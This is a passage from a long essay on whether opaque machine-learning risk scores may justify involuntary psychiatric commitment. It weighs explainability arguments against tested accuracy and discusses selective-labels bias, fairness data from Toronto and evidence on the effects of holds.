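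A general account of the model may be enough to let people correct mistakes. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent debt notices to welfare recipients after assuming that they had earned their income evenly over the year. People with seasonal or irregular work therefore appeared to have received too much in benefits. Vredenburgh points out that once campaigners had publicized the method, recipients could correct mistakes without a detailed account of how the system had handled their own cases.

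To help people find less obvious errors, Huang and Grote propose letting them ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker. Owen's case worker could ask what his score would be if he had never had any contact with the police. The limit is necessary because someone who asks enough questions may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Huang and Grote admit that this would be expensive and don't say how much expense is acceptable. They also assume, for simplicity, that the decision depends only on the model, whereas Owen would also need to know how the physician used the score.

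### Power that the public can check

Owen's neighbors might also want an explanation, because the hospital detains people under powers that a legislature granted on the public's behalf. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, builds an argument on this:

1. Those who have power over others must normally use it within set limits and with authorization from the community.
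2. Their power is legitimate and authorized only if members of the community can determine whether they meet these conditions.
3. The community cannot determine this if nobody can explain how they reach their decisions.
4. So those who use a program to exercise power must be able to explain their decisions to a reasonably competent citizen.

Lazar defends premise 2 with an imaginary town that appoints 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them in secret and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter and claims to be a constable. Lazar argues that even if the stranger is telling the truth, the town has failed to give him authority over you, because neither you nor anyone else can confirm his appointment.

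On this view, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the person affected. Lazar suggests that if officials confine the right person by an illegitimate procedure, that person may have no valid complaint, although everyone else does. He thinks officials must be able to explain a decision on request but need not explain every one, and that an account of the whole decision system may be enough.

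Publishing the details of a psychiatric case would violate the patient's privacy, but a county could publish the rules its program applies, the data it uses, who chose the cut-off of 0.40, and how often physicians hold the people it flags, without naming anyone. Such a report would do little for Owen while he was locked in. The legitimacy argument gives him the same claim his neighbors have as citizens, and any more personal claim needs the argument from self-advocacy.

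Lazar argues that the public should be able to find out, among other things, whether the program treats similar people alike, whether a small change in someone's data would have reversed the result, and whether engineers chose arbitrarily between equally good models that would treat some people differently. The two Danish models show that the last possibility is realistic. They ranked patients almost equally well, but one correctly predicted noticeably more involuntary admissions, so whether a hospital flagged certain patients would have depended on which model it bought. A hospital can find such differences by running both models, even if nobody understands either.

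Other items on the list require more knowledge of the model. Lazar wants officials to make the right decision for the right reasons, and he thinks developers should, where possible, show how much each feature contributes. Reuben Binns defends a related requirement based on the philosophical idea of public reason. Huang and Grote quote him as saying that rules and decisions must be justifiable by common principles and must not depend on controversial claims that citizens could reasonably reject.

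The Los Angeles model of children's detentions, which relied partly on an index of neighborhood disadvantage, shows how a program might fail this requirement. A hospital that used a similar model to decide whom to hold would confine some people partly because their neighbors were poor. Many citizens could reasonably reject that, even if it made the predictions more accurate. But they could object only if they knew that the index had a large effect, and a list of the inputs to the model's 600 trees would not show that.

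### Facts about Owen and facts about people like him

A hospital could fully explain its decision and still wrong the patient. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) imagine a judge who decides bail by flipping a coin and openly says so. Her procedure is transparent, but she has not considered the defendant's claims. Conversely, physicians often cannot explain how their diagnostic methods work, but this does not mean they have withheld anything they owe their patients. Grant and colleagues conclude that the main problem with opaque models is how officials make decisions, more than what they disclose.

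Many people have a similar objection to risk scores, which is that officials should judge each person as an individual:

1. The state may confine a person only on the basis of evidence about that person.
2. A score is evidence only about how often an event occurs among people with similar records.
3. So the state may not confine a person on the basis of a score.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) contains a well-known defense of the distinction behind this argument. In her example, a taxi weaving across the road at night forces a driver to swerve and crash. The driver could not see the taxi's color, but six of the ten taxis in town that night belonged to the Red Cab company. Red Cab is therefore more likely than not to be responsible, which is ordinarily enough to win a civil case, yet making the company pay on that evidence alone seems wrong. Testimony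 from a witness who saw a red taxi would be different, even though witnesses make mistakes. Thomson argues that the testimony has an appropriate causal connection to the accident, because the witness says the taxi was red as a result of seeing it. Red Cab's share of the taxis would have been the same whichever company's taxi had caused the crash.

Frederick Schauer replied in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence depends on generalizations. A court believes the witness because people with decent eyesight usually get colors right. Ruth's physician likewise thinks nine days without food is dangerous because of what starvation has done to other people. If premise 2 disqualifies the program's score, it also disqualifies the physician's forecast, and nobody could be committed. Schauer seems right, so the argument fails as it stands.

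Thomson's idea about causes can still save part of it. The harm that would justify commitment has not happened yet, so it cannot have caused any of the evidence. But some evidence concerns things that could help cause the harm, such as Owen's lack of sleep or his anger at his neighbor. The clerk's mistake could not make Owen violent, and the word "Thursday" in a Danish patient's notes presumably could not make an admission less likely. An opaque model combines both kinds of evidence in one number, and Owen's physician cannot tell how much of the 0.44 comes from each. Grant and colleagues note that if officials should give individualized evidence special weight, they have a further reason to avoid opaque models, because they could not tell whether they were doing so.

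For their main argument, which does not depend on Thomson's distinction, they imagine a defendant with a long criminal record. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumor caused his crimes and that surgeons have since removed it. A recidivism program would still rate him high-risk, because its designers never included evidence of this kind. Even if the program is very accurate on average, a judge who followed it and ignored the neurologist would treat the defendant unfairly.

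Suppose Owen has a similar excuse. A week before the argument with his neighbor, he began taking a high dose of prednisone, a steroid, for his asthma. Steroids can cause mania, and the physician has now stopped the drug. If the program uses no medication data, she can see that its score leaves out something important and give the score less weight. But if medication is among its hundreds of inputs, the steroid may have been counted as a temporary cause, or as one more prescription in the file of a sick man. She can't tell whether the 0.44 already accounts for the drug, so she doesn't know whether to adjust it. To decide well, the physician herself needs to know something about how the model works, whether or not Owen ever challenges her.

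Opacity also makes it harder to exclude evidence that officials should not use. Grant and colleagues point out that a model can infer race or gender from other data even after developers remove those fields, and that officials have a duty to take reasonable steps against this. They claim only that officials have a duty to avoid opaque models in many contexts, and they accept that other considerations can outweigh the reasons for that duty. They also accept that accuracy is part of what officials owe people.

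### When nobody believes the patient

A psychiatric patient has a particular difficulty in answering evidence, because other people may take her answer as a symptom. This suggests an argument that applies less strongly to borrowers or job applicants:

1. Clinicians and judges often give a psychiatric patient's account of herself less weight than it deserves.
2. An unexplained score makes this worse, because it adds an apparently objective reason to disbelieve her and gives her nothing specific to deny.
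3. Respect for the patient requires a fair chance to answer the evidence against her.
4. So those who confine her should not rely on an unexplained score.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for giving someone's word too little credit out of prejudice. It is hard to tell how common this is in commitment, since some patients really are mistaken about themselves and a physician has to allow for that. Kenneth Donaldson's long confinement, based on a belief that his superintendent could not later explain, shows how serious it can be.

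Suppose Owen's physician does mention the 2017 entry, and he tells her that the police never suspected him of anything, but the screen shows otherwise. Psychiatrists often describe patients who do not recognize their illness as lacking insight, and she could easily interpret his denial that way. The clerk's mistake would then count against him both in the score and in how she interprets his truthful answer.

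However, a score can also help a patient whom nobody believes. If a relative had invented the story about the hammer to get Owen out of the house, a low score might give the physician a reason to doubt it. A points table that everyone could read would do the same damage as the 600 trees if it gave Owen three points for an assault he did not commit. Much of the disrespect comes from treating the record as settled and the patient's answer as a symptom, which can happen with any model or without one. The physician can remedy this by telling Owen what the record says, asking for his account, and having someone check it before she relies on the entry. Opacity matters to this argument mainly when it keeps her from knowing which entries to ask him about.

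### Reasons for the decision or the workings of the model

The argument from respect requires giving the patient the reasons for the decision and the main facts behind them, in a form that he or someone helping him can answer, but it doesn't require tracing a score through the model's decision trees. The self-advocacy argument requires a similar explanation for most purposes, though a patient may also need to know in general terms what an input such as "police contact" means and why it counts. The legitimacy argument requires an account of the whole system, including which features have a large effect, but usually not an explanation of each score. The argument from individual treatment requires the most detail about how the model works, because a physician who gives weight to a score needs to know whether it already reflects the facts she is considering.

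*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) likewise concludes that the ability to explain decisions is what matters. It argues that people can explain their decisions even with support from an opaque system, as long as the system does not largely replace their own decision-making. Ruth's physician meets that condition because she can cite the nine days without food and would have held Ruth even without the program.

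Owen's physician could write an equally respectable note saying that he threatened a neighbor and fetched a hammer. But Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish normative reasons, which justify an action, from motivating reasons, which move someone to act. The threat might justify the hold, but it didn't move her to order it, because she already knew about it when she was inclined to send him home. If she wrote the note honestly, she would say that she held Owen because the program flagged him. He could then fairly ask why it did, and he would be owed an answer about the model even if people are normally owed only the reasons for a decision.

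## Why might tested accuracy be enough without an explanation?

Nobody at the hospital can say in usable terms why the program flagged Owen, but the hospital might tell him that in careful tests the program predicted violence better than its physicians did. A defender of the program would say that this accuracy made it reasonable to hold him, just as it is reasonable to prescribe a drug that works for reasons nobody understands.

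Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether AI in medicine must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend toward one. They name the philosopher Alex John London as the leading proponent of putting accuracy first.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

London, who set out the argument in 2019, argues that medicine mostly lacks the kind of knowledge that lets experts in some other fields explain their decisions. Structural engineers, for example, can say why a bridge will hold because they understand the forces involved. Physicians, by contrast, prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century and still aren't sure how it works. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, disagree with London but collect similar examples from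 other writers, including penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy. If the hospital diagnosed Owen with bipolar disorder, it might well treat him with lithium, and few people would object that its mechanism is uncertain.

Acting on confident explanations has also harmed people. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made a recurrence less likely, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another of London's examples, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is this patchy, we should trust a careful test of whether something works more than a plausible account of why it should. He considers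 a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something else in return.

Lower accuracy can also lead hospitals to confine people unnecessarily. For example, an opaque program might flag 135 of every 1,000 people evaluated, including 40 who would otherwise harm themselves or someone else, while a readable program might have to flag 170 to identify the same 40. If the hospital held everyone flagged, using the readable program would mean confining 35 more people per 1,000 who would have harmed nobody. They would all get a clear explanation, but most would presumably prefer to be free. Researchers disagree about whether opaque models are more accurate in this way.

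London's argument is close to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, even if the believer can't describe that process. People can trust their eyesight without knowing any optics. Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma apply the theory to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that a physician can be justified in believing an opaque program's result if she has good evidence that the program is reliable, but that this evidence is not enough to justify acting on the result. Good tests could entitle Owen's physician to believe that people with records like his have a 44% risk of the predicted event, but she would still have to decide whether that risk is high enough to confine him.

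Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want to understand an algorithm for some further purpose, such as checking whether its results are justified or whether it discriminates, and that they can often achieve that purpose in other ways. For example, a hospital that suspects its program of overestimating Black patients' risk can compare error rates for Black and white patients without understanding how the program makes its predictions.

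A well-known study of pneumonia seems to count against relying on tested accuracy alone. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network predicted deaths more accurately than other methods, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home might have sent away some of the patients who most needed treatment. Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

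London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needed that care, because nobody had tested it on that question. He would allow a model only for the specific decision it has been tested on. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to commitment, because confining people changes what they go on to do.

### What a careful test would include

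The argument from accuracy gives no support to a program that only its vendor has tested. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, calls for rigorous, independent testing and continuous monitoring. He also wants each model to have a stated use, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. For a program that informs emergency commitments, adequate testing would include at least:

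- A precise statement of the use, such as estimating the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days if an adult on an emergency hold goes home. Evidence that the program helps a clinic decide whom to phone would not be enough.
- External validation at several hospitals, including some with very different commitment rates.
- Calibration near the cut-off, which the Danish study had too few high-risk patients to check.
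- Error rates for each group of patients, since a model can do much worse for some groups, as PRIME did for Black patients in Ontario.
- A prospective trial that compares physicians who see the score with physicians who don't, and that counts deaths, injuries and days of confinement as well as correct predictions.
- Monitoring for any decline in performance after the hospital adopts the program, with a named person who can switch it off.

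None of the models described so far has passed all of these tests for emergency commitment, and most of their developers intended them for other uses. For now, the argument supports developing and testing such a program more than it supports using one.

### How accurate are physicians?

A program might improve on current practice without being very accurate, because a hospital without one relies on the physician's own forecast. London points out that psychologists such as Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes have argued for decades that simple formulas often predict better than clinicians, who routinely overestimate their ability.

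*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes a study that compared clinicians' ratings of suicide risk with machine-learning models at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts. Kate Bentley, Chris Kennedy and colleagues analyzed assessments of 89,957 patients by 2,577 clinicians. After each structured assessment, the clinician rated the patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers built their models from the 87 items that clinicians had recorded during the assessments, and looked for emergency visits for a suicide attempt over the next 90 days.

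| Where the assessment took place | Patients who attempted suicide within 90 days | AUROC of clinicians' ratings | AUROC of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinic | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient ward | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Emergency patients most resemble people facing commitment, and clinicians' predictions were least accurate for them. Among 1,000 such patients, about 24 would attempt suicide within 90 days and 976 would not. On average, the clinicians' ratings would rank about 390 of those 976 as higher risk than a patient who did attempt suicide (counting ties as half), while the model would rank about 234 that way. The model used only what clinicians had written down, so they had apparently collected useful information without making the best use of it.

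The comparison probably makes the clinicians look worse than they were. A four-level rating cannot rank patients as finely as a model's probability. Clinicians also presumably did more to protect the patients they rated as high-risk, and whenever that prevented an attempt, a correct rating would look like a mistake. The study did not test whether clinicians predict better when they see the model's estimate, so the 0.76 applies only to the model used alone.

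An Australian study, *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks*, also found that a model predicted suicide risk better than clinicians' assessments did. But this was a fairly weak test of what clinicians could predict, because they were filling in a checklist whose main purpose was to document, for medical and legal reasons, that someone had considered the risk of suicide.

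Neither study shows that a model has to be opaque to do better than clinicians. Meehl and Dawes were defending simple formulas, and a readable model might have beaten these clinicians too.

Clinicians' mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. In Toronto, Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) compared staff ratings of violence risk with recorded violence among 7,424 acute psychiatric patients. Men were more likely than women to receive a high-risk rating without becoming violent, and Black, Indigenous and Middle Eastern patients were more likely than white patients to do so. When the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, these differences shrank or lost statistical significance, but patients brought in by police were still about twice as likely as those who came by themselves to receive a high-risk rating without becoming violent.

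The adjusted figures do not show that race was irrelevant, because race still affects the rating indirectly if police bring in Black patients more often and staff treat a police escort as a sign of danger. Dharma and colleagues conclude that factors such as police admission, housing and severe mental illness were the main sources of the racial differences. Some apparent false alarms may also have been correct warnings, because staff can take precautions that prevent harm by a patient they consider dangerous.

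A program trained on hospital records could learn to treat police arrival in the same way. The hospital could check for this by scoring every patient again as if they had arrived by themselves. It could not run that check on a physician, and it would also struggle to measure an individual physician's accuracy. The average physician in the Allegheny County study handled only about 39 first-time evaluations, so if 5% of those patients later had the predicted event, the hospital would have about two events by which to judge the physician. It could measure a program's accuracy much better because the program scores thousands of people.

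### Is it a double standard to ask more of a program?

Physicians may also be unable to explain their own decisions. Hatherley and colleagues quote John Zerilli and colleagues, who observe that people are often mistaken about their real motives and invent rationalizations afterwards. Owen's physician might sincerely tell a judge that she held him because of the hammer, although the score had changed her mind.

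In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues argue that some proposals hold algorithms to a standard that people could not meet. When people ask someone to explain a decision, they want reasons they can recognize, such as what the person believed and was trying to achieve, rather than an account of what happened in the person's brain. The paper argues that explanations of algorithmic decisions should generally aim at the same level.

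Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that some situations require more transparency from algorithms than from people. Commitment is plausibly one of them, because a program can repeat the same mistake wherever hospitals use it. If one physician overreacts to old police records, Owen may see a more careful one next time, but if every hospital in the county buys the same program, he will face its misreading of "police contact" at all of them.

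People can also anticipate other people's mistakes more easily than a model's. A judge can guess that a physician was tired, or was frightened by the story about the hammer. Most judges would not suspect that the word "Thursday" in a patient's notes might have lowered a model's score.

Zerilli and colleagues' comparison is a reason not to demand a full trace through the program's 600 trees. But holding the program and the physician to the same standard would still require recognizable reasons. If the physician writes that fetching a hammer shows that Owen is dangerous, his lawyer can ask why she released another man who had done the same. Her stated reason may not be what really moved her, but others can still point out errors in it. The lawyer has no comparable way to challenge the number 0.44.

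### What cross-examination is worth

A lawyer can also cross-examine a physician, asking questions that no program can answer. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on cross-examination in *Barefoot* when it allowed doubtful predictions of violence as evidence. But critics say that commitment hearings leave very little time for it.

*Involuntary Civil Commitment as Mass Incarceration* (Campbell, 2023) gives the average length of a commitment hearing as 4 to 9 minutes, citing a 2018 article by the law professor Michael Perlin. The numbers are probably much older, because they match three studies that the U.S. Supreme Court listed in a footnote in *Parham v. J.R.* (1979). A 1966 study found a mean of 3.8 minutes, and studies from 1964 and 1974 each found 9.2 minutes. The 1974 study covered only 21 hearings. All three studies predate the Court's decisions in *O'Connor* and *Addington*, so they are weak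 evidence about hearings today.

Later evidence suggests that hearings are still short. In 2007, a Virginia commission asked judges about every commitment hearing held in May. The Washington Times (2007) reported its preliminary findings: about 60% of roughly 1,400 hearings took less than 15 minutes, and nearly all took less than half an hour. Lederer (2022), in *Not So Civil Commitment*, describes hearings that end within minutes, in which lawyers are often passive and patients rarely get to speak.

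Sometimes nobody challenges the physician. *The Negotiation of Involuntary Civil Commitment* (1984) found that in one court, lawyers and hospital staff tended to settle cases informally before presenting them to the judge. In North Carolina's *In re J.R.* (2022), the state provided no lawyer to present its side, so the judge questioned the treating physician and drew out testimony that supported commitment. According to *Patients’ Due Process Rights Are Not Automatically Violated during Civil Commitment Hearings*, the state's highest court held that the judge had not violated the patient's right to an impartial tribunal.

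A defender of opaque models could also cite *Parham*. The U.S. Supreme Court held in that case that parents could place a child in a state mental hospital without a formal hearing if an independent physician agreed, and it suggested that the protection of adversary hearings might be "more illusory than real". But the physician had to interview the child and consult all the usual sources of information, which is far more than a program does. The case also concerned children whose parents had asked for their admission. A year later, in *Vitek*, the Court upheld an adversary hearing for an adult prisoner.

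Cross-examination therefore protects fewer patients than one might expect. In Allegheny County, about half of emergency holds end without the hospital asking a court to extend them, so nobody questions the physician in those cases. Still, short hearings are a reason to improve hearings, and they don't seem to justify relying on evidence that nobody can question. A competent lawyer with ten minutes could at least find out whether the physician had considered the steroid Owen was taking. The program's vendor could at best run the program again without the prescription and report the difference.

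### When better predictions don't help patients

Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate prediction does not help a patient unless someone interprets it correctly and acts on it. Experts sometimes reject a program's advice even after it has performed well, particularly if they have seen it make a mistake. Hatherley and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts are more likely to reject the advice when the program seems opaque.

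A program that identifies more people at risk could still protect fewer of them if physicians act on its flags less often. In an invented example, an opaque program flags 45 of the 50 people who will attempt suicide, and a readable one flags 40. If physicians act on two-thirds of the opaque program's correct flags and nine-tenths of the readable program's, they will protect 30 people with the opaque program and 36 with the readable one. A full comparison would also include false alarms, since a physician who distrusts a program may spare some people it has flagged by mistake.

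Physicians' needs also depend on how they use the program. In a study that Hatherley and colleagues describe, some medical practitioners wanted an AI system for medical images to be as accurate as possible, but others only wanted it to mark suspicious areas for them to examine themselves. Owen's physician could likewise use a score as a prompt to look harder. But she has only the number 0.44, without a marked area to examine as a pathologist would have. If the program had flagged the 2017 police contact, she could have asked Owen about it.

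This objection does not rule out opaque models. Hatherley and colleagues accept that such models could bring substantial benefits, and they oppose only a blanket rule that accuracy comes first. A good trial could also settle whether to use a particular program. If patients did better when physicians saw its scores, another program's being easier to understand would matter little unless patients did even better with that one.

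### How a commitment score differs from a drug

The comparison with drugs depends on the quality of the evidence. Physicians trust a drug they can't explain because researchers have given it to some patients but not others and compared the results. A validation study of a commitment score shows how well the score predicts, but not whether patients are better off when physicians use it.

Drug trial results also tend to carry over to new places better than a model's test results do. Blackman and Veerapen quote the objection that a model can perform much worse even at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease surpassed expert ophthalmologists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many images impossible for it to grade. More testing could meet this objection, although each hospital might have to repeat some of it.

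The same review contains a second objection to comparing a risk score with lithium. A physician who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. She could decide against it if his age or ethnicity made him very different from the people in the trials. With a risk score, nobody can say how the inputs led the program to single out Owen. Validation on different groups of patients would help, since it could show whether the program works for people like him. But the physician still would not know whether the score already reflected his steroid treatment.

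Patients also usually agree to take a drug, and they can stop. The person who bears its risks is normally the one who hopes to benefit. Owen did not agree to the hold, and since the danger was to someone else, much of the benefit would go to his neighbor. Hatherley and colleagues mention a citizens' jury study in which participants were less likely to favor explanations over accuracy in health care than in other settings. That finding may not apply to commitment, which happens in a hospital but resembles an arrest in some ways.

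London could answer that hospitals also give drugs without consent, including during emergency holds in Pennsylvania. But the law generally requires more than proof that a drug works, however strong, before anyone can force a patient to take it, as Quebec's court hearings on treatment show. A patient choosing a drug mainly needs to know whether it is likely to help him, but Owen can also ask what entitles the hospital to hold him.

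## Can accuracy be tested when commitment changes the outcome?

The argument for relying on a well-tested program assumes that someone can test it. A weather service can check a forecast of rain by seeing whether it rains, because the forecast has no effect on the weather. But if a hospital predicts that Owen will be violent and then holds him, nobody will find out what he would have done at home with his sister. If he hurts no one on the ward, the prediction may have been wrong, or the hold may have prevented the violence.

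Physicians' own predictions have the same problem. It matters more for an opaque program, because its defenders offer test results in place of reasons.

### What would the committed patients have done?

In a 2017 paper on decisions such as bail, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem. An earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed, which can leave a model's accuracy uncertain.

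Suppose a program gives 200 people high scores. Physicians commit 150 of them and release the other 50, and 10 of those 50 seriously harm themselves or someone else within three months. The hospital wants to know how many of the 200 would have done so if it had released everyone. If none of the 150 committed patients would have, the answer is 10 out of 200, or 5%. If all of them would have, it is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The hospital's records are consistent with any rate from 5% to 80%.

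The 20% rate among the released patients is a sound estimate of the true rate only if the physicians' choices were unrelated to how dangerous the patients were. If the committed patients were on average at least as dangerous as the released ones, the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

The range is 75 percentage points wide because physicians committed 75% of the group, and more data of the same kind, even from 200,000 patients, would not narrow it. In Allegheny County, where physicians hold 78% of the people they evaluate, the range for everyone evaluated would be 78 points wide. For patients of the 46 physicians who committed everyone, it would run from 0% to 100%.

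Selective labels can also distort the program itself. If developers train it only on released patients, it learns from people whom physicians thought safe enough to send home. If they include committed patients and record them as harmless, the program may learn that the most alarming signs predict safety, because physicians always commit people who have them. The pneumonia network made a similar mistake about asthma.

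*Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting* studied patients in German forensic hospitals, which treat offenders with mental illness. It included only patients whose hospitals had already granted them unsupervised leave. The researchers acknowledge that these patients had probably progressed further in treatment than others, so selection could explain why the study found relatively little aggression.

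### How to narrow the range

Differences in how often physicians release patients can help test a model's accuracy. Suppose patients are assigned to physicians at random, and one physician releases 60 of every 100 high-scoring patients. If 9 of those 60 harm someone, the rate if all 100 were released would be between 9% and 49%, because the outcomes for the other 40 are unknown. Because assignment is random, the same range applies to high-scoring patients who saw stricter physicians. Lakkaraju and colleagues used a similar idea to evaluate models, starting with the most lenient decision-makers because they leave the fewest outcomes unobserved.

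In Allegheny County this would not narrow the range very much. Emanuel and colleagues report that even reluctant physicians, at the 5th percentile, held 64% of the people they evaluated, so the range for their patients would still be 64 points wide. The most reluctant physician held only 11%, but probably saw too few patients to provide much evidence. If a program is meant to make physicians more consistent, its success would also make their disagreements less useful for testing whether it is right.

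Changes in law or policy, which researchers can't arrange, sometimes release people whom officials would otherwise have kept. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against New York's practice of keeping some prisoners in prison-run mental hospitals after their sentences ended, without the review that other patients received. The state moved 967 patients to ordinary psychiatric hospitals, although officials had considered them too dangerous to be there. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed the patients and found that only about a fifth assaulted anyone over the next four years. This is useful evidence that officials had overestimated the danger, but only a rough guide to what happens when a hospital sends people straight home.

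A randomized trial would give the clearest answer, but Emanuel and colleagues say in their FAQ that it would be unethical to choose at random whom to hospitalize. That is surely right for patients whom every physician would hold. It is less obvious for patients on whom physicians would disagree, since their freedom already depends on which physician is available. Even so, a hospital that released a patient at random would struggle to justify the decision if that patient died.

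A trial that compares physicians who see the program's score with physicians who don't would be less troubling, because physicians would still make every decision. It would not show what each committed patient would have done otherwise, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the program mostly needs to know whether people fare better when physicians have the score. The main drawback is that the trial would have to be large, because suicide and serious violence are rare.

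### Records of past practice

Even when an outcome is visible, the record of it may be wrong. A program trained on past commitments, like the Danish model, learns to predict whom clinicians commit, and one trained on reports of aggression learns to predict what staff notice and write down.

A Toronto study examined how such a program's errors differ between groups. *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care*, published in *npj Mental Health Research* in March 2026, used the records of 17,703 patients over 42,719 observation days between 2016 and 2022. The researchers compared several methods for predicting aggressive incidents and chose a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Its AUROC was 0.81.

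The false-positive rate is the share of incident-free observation days that the program flagged. The preprint's *Supplementary methods* give this rate for each group, along with the share of incidents the program caught. The last column below comes from the patient counts in the same document.

| Patients | False-positive rate | Incidents caught | Patients with a recorded incident |
|---|---|---|---|
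| Middle Eastern | 8.0% | 38% | 6.7% |
| Black | 6.9% | 28% | 7.1% |
| Indigenous | 5.5% | 31% | 2.9% |
| Mixed heritage | 5.3% | 33% | 3.2% |
| White | 4.0% | 31% | 3.6% |
| South Asian | 3.6% | 26% | 3.7% |
| Asian | 3.2% | 24% | 2.9% |
| Latin American | 3.1% | 38% | 3.6% |
| Brought by police | 9.4% | 42% | 8.3% |
| Came by themselves | 3.3% | 32% | 1.7% |
| Brought by friends or family | 2.6% | 22% | 2.4% |
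| Unstable housing or none | 8.3% | 46% | 6.5% |
| Supportive housing | 5.0% | 23% | 4.3% |
| Own home | 3.3% | 29% | 2.9% |
| Renting | 3.2% | 29% | 3.0% |
| Living with family | 2.7% | 25% | 3.6% |

On days without an incident, patients who arrived with the police were nearly three times as likely to get a false alarm as those who came by themselves. Black patients were about 1.7 times as likely to get one as white patients. Middle Eastern men had the highest false-alarm rate of any combination of race and gender, at 9.3%. The figures for some of the smaller groups are unreliable, since only 14 Indigenous and 18 Latin American patients had any recorded incident.

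A defender of the program could point out that the groups with the most false alarms mostly had more incidents too. When one group has a higher base rate, a well-calibrated program will usually give its members higher scores and therefore flag more of them by mistake. Working back from the study's F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and PPV, gives a PPV of roughly 14% for Black patients and 16% for white patients. A flag was therefore about equally likely to be right in either group, though most flags in both were wrong.

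The critic's complaint is also correct. Among patients who did nothing aggressive, the program wrongly flagged Black patients more often, and it did not catch more of the incidents that Black patients were involved in. People had much the same argument over COMPAS, the sentencing program in Eric Loomis's case. When base rates differ, an imperfect program generally cannot equalize both the PPV and the error rates, so someone has to decide which matters more. For commitment, there is a strong case for prioritizing the false-positive rate, because it measures the risk that a person who would have harmed nobody is wrongly flagged.

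Both arguments assume the incident records are accurate, but the records may be wrong. If staff expect trouble from a man who arrived in handcuffs, they may watch him more closely and write up a raised voice that they would ignore in someone else. His group's recorded incident rate would then be too high, and some of the program's false alarms would be recorded as correct predictions. Testing the program on more records from the same staff could not reveal these errors.

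Better records of aggression would make accuracy easier to test. In the German study, therapists used a single form to rate each patient's verbal aggression over six months. The researchers say this form is not comparable to validated ones, which mostly record each incident. A hospital could also count only injuries that needed treatment. Counting these depends less on the observer's judgment, but they are much rarer.

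The Toronto researchers want hospitals to reduce such disparities before relying on these predictions. They also think a program's unfair errors can reveal inequities in care. If the program raises so many false alarms about patients brought in by police, for instance, the hospital might ask what happens to those patients between arrival and admission to the ward.

### High risk does not mean that a hold will help

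A program could predict patients' risk of violence correctly and still lead a hospital to commit the wrong people. Suppose that Owen's risk is 44% if he goes home and 46% if the hospital holds him, because he would lose his job. Another patient's risk is 20% at home but would fall to 8% after a hold. The program would correctly rank Owen as the higher risk. If the hospital had one bed and followed that ranking, it would hold Owen, which would raise his risk by 2 percentage points, and send home the patient whose risk would have fallen by 12 points with a hold.

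This would hardly matter if holds almost always reduced danger. The best evidence that they sometimes don't comes from Allegheny County. A simple comparison there shows no significant difference in later deaths or violent-crime charges between the people physicians held and those they released. This could mean that holds do nothing, or that physicians held riskier people and the holds lowered their risk to the same level as that of the people released.

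To separate these possibilities, Emanuel and colleagues relied on how emergency departments assign patients. When a physician finishes a case, she normally takes the most urgent one on the list, so chance largely decides whether a patient gets a strict or a lenient physician. The researchers compared patients who arrived at the same hospital in the same month and at the same time of day. They included only adults under 65 having their first evaluation, because hospitals sometimes match children, older people and returning patients with particular physicians. Patients' recorded characteristics did not predict how strict their physicians were, which is evidence that assignment was close to random.

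Invented numbers show roughly how the calculation works. Suppose 2,000 patients see strict physicians, who hold 1,800 of them, and 2,000 similar patients see lenient physicians, who hold 1,300. If 13 more people in the first group later face violent-crime charges, the most likely explanation is the extra 500 holds. Dividing 13 by 500 gives an increase of 2.6 percentage points in the rate of such charges among the judgment-call cases, whom only the strict physicians hold. The method can't measure the effect on people whom every physician would hold.

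The researchers found that holds made both outcomes more likely for judgment-call patients in the three months after the evaluation. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome within three months | If released | If held | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent-crime charge | 3.3% | 5.9% | 2.6 points (0.4 to 4.8) |
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.0 point (0.2 to 1.8) |

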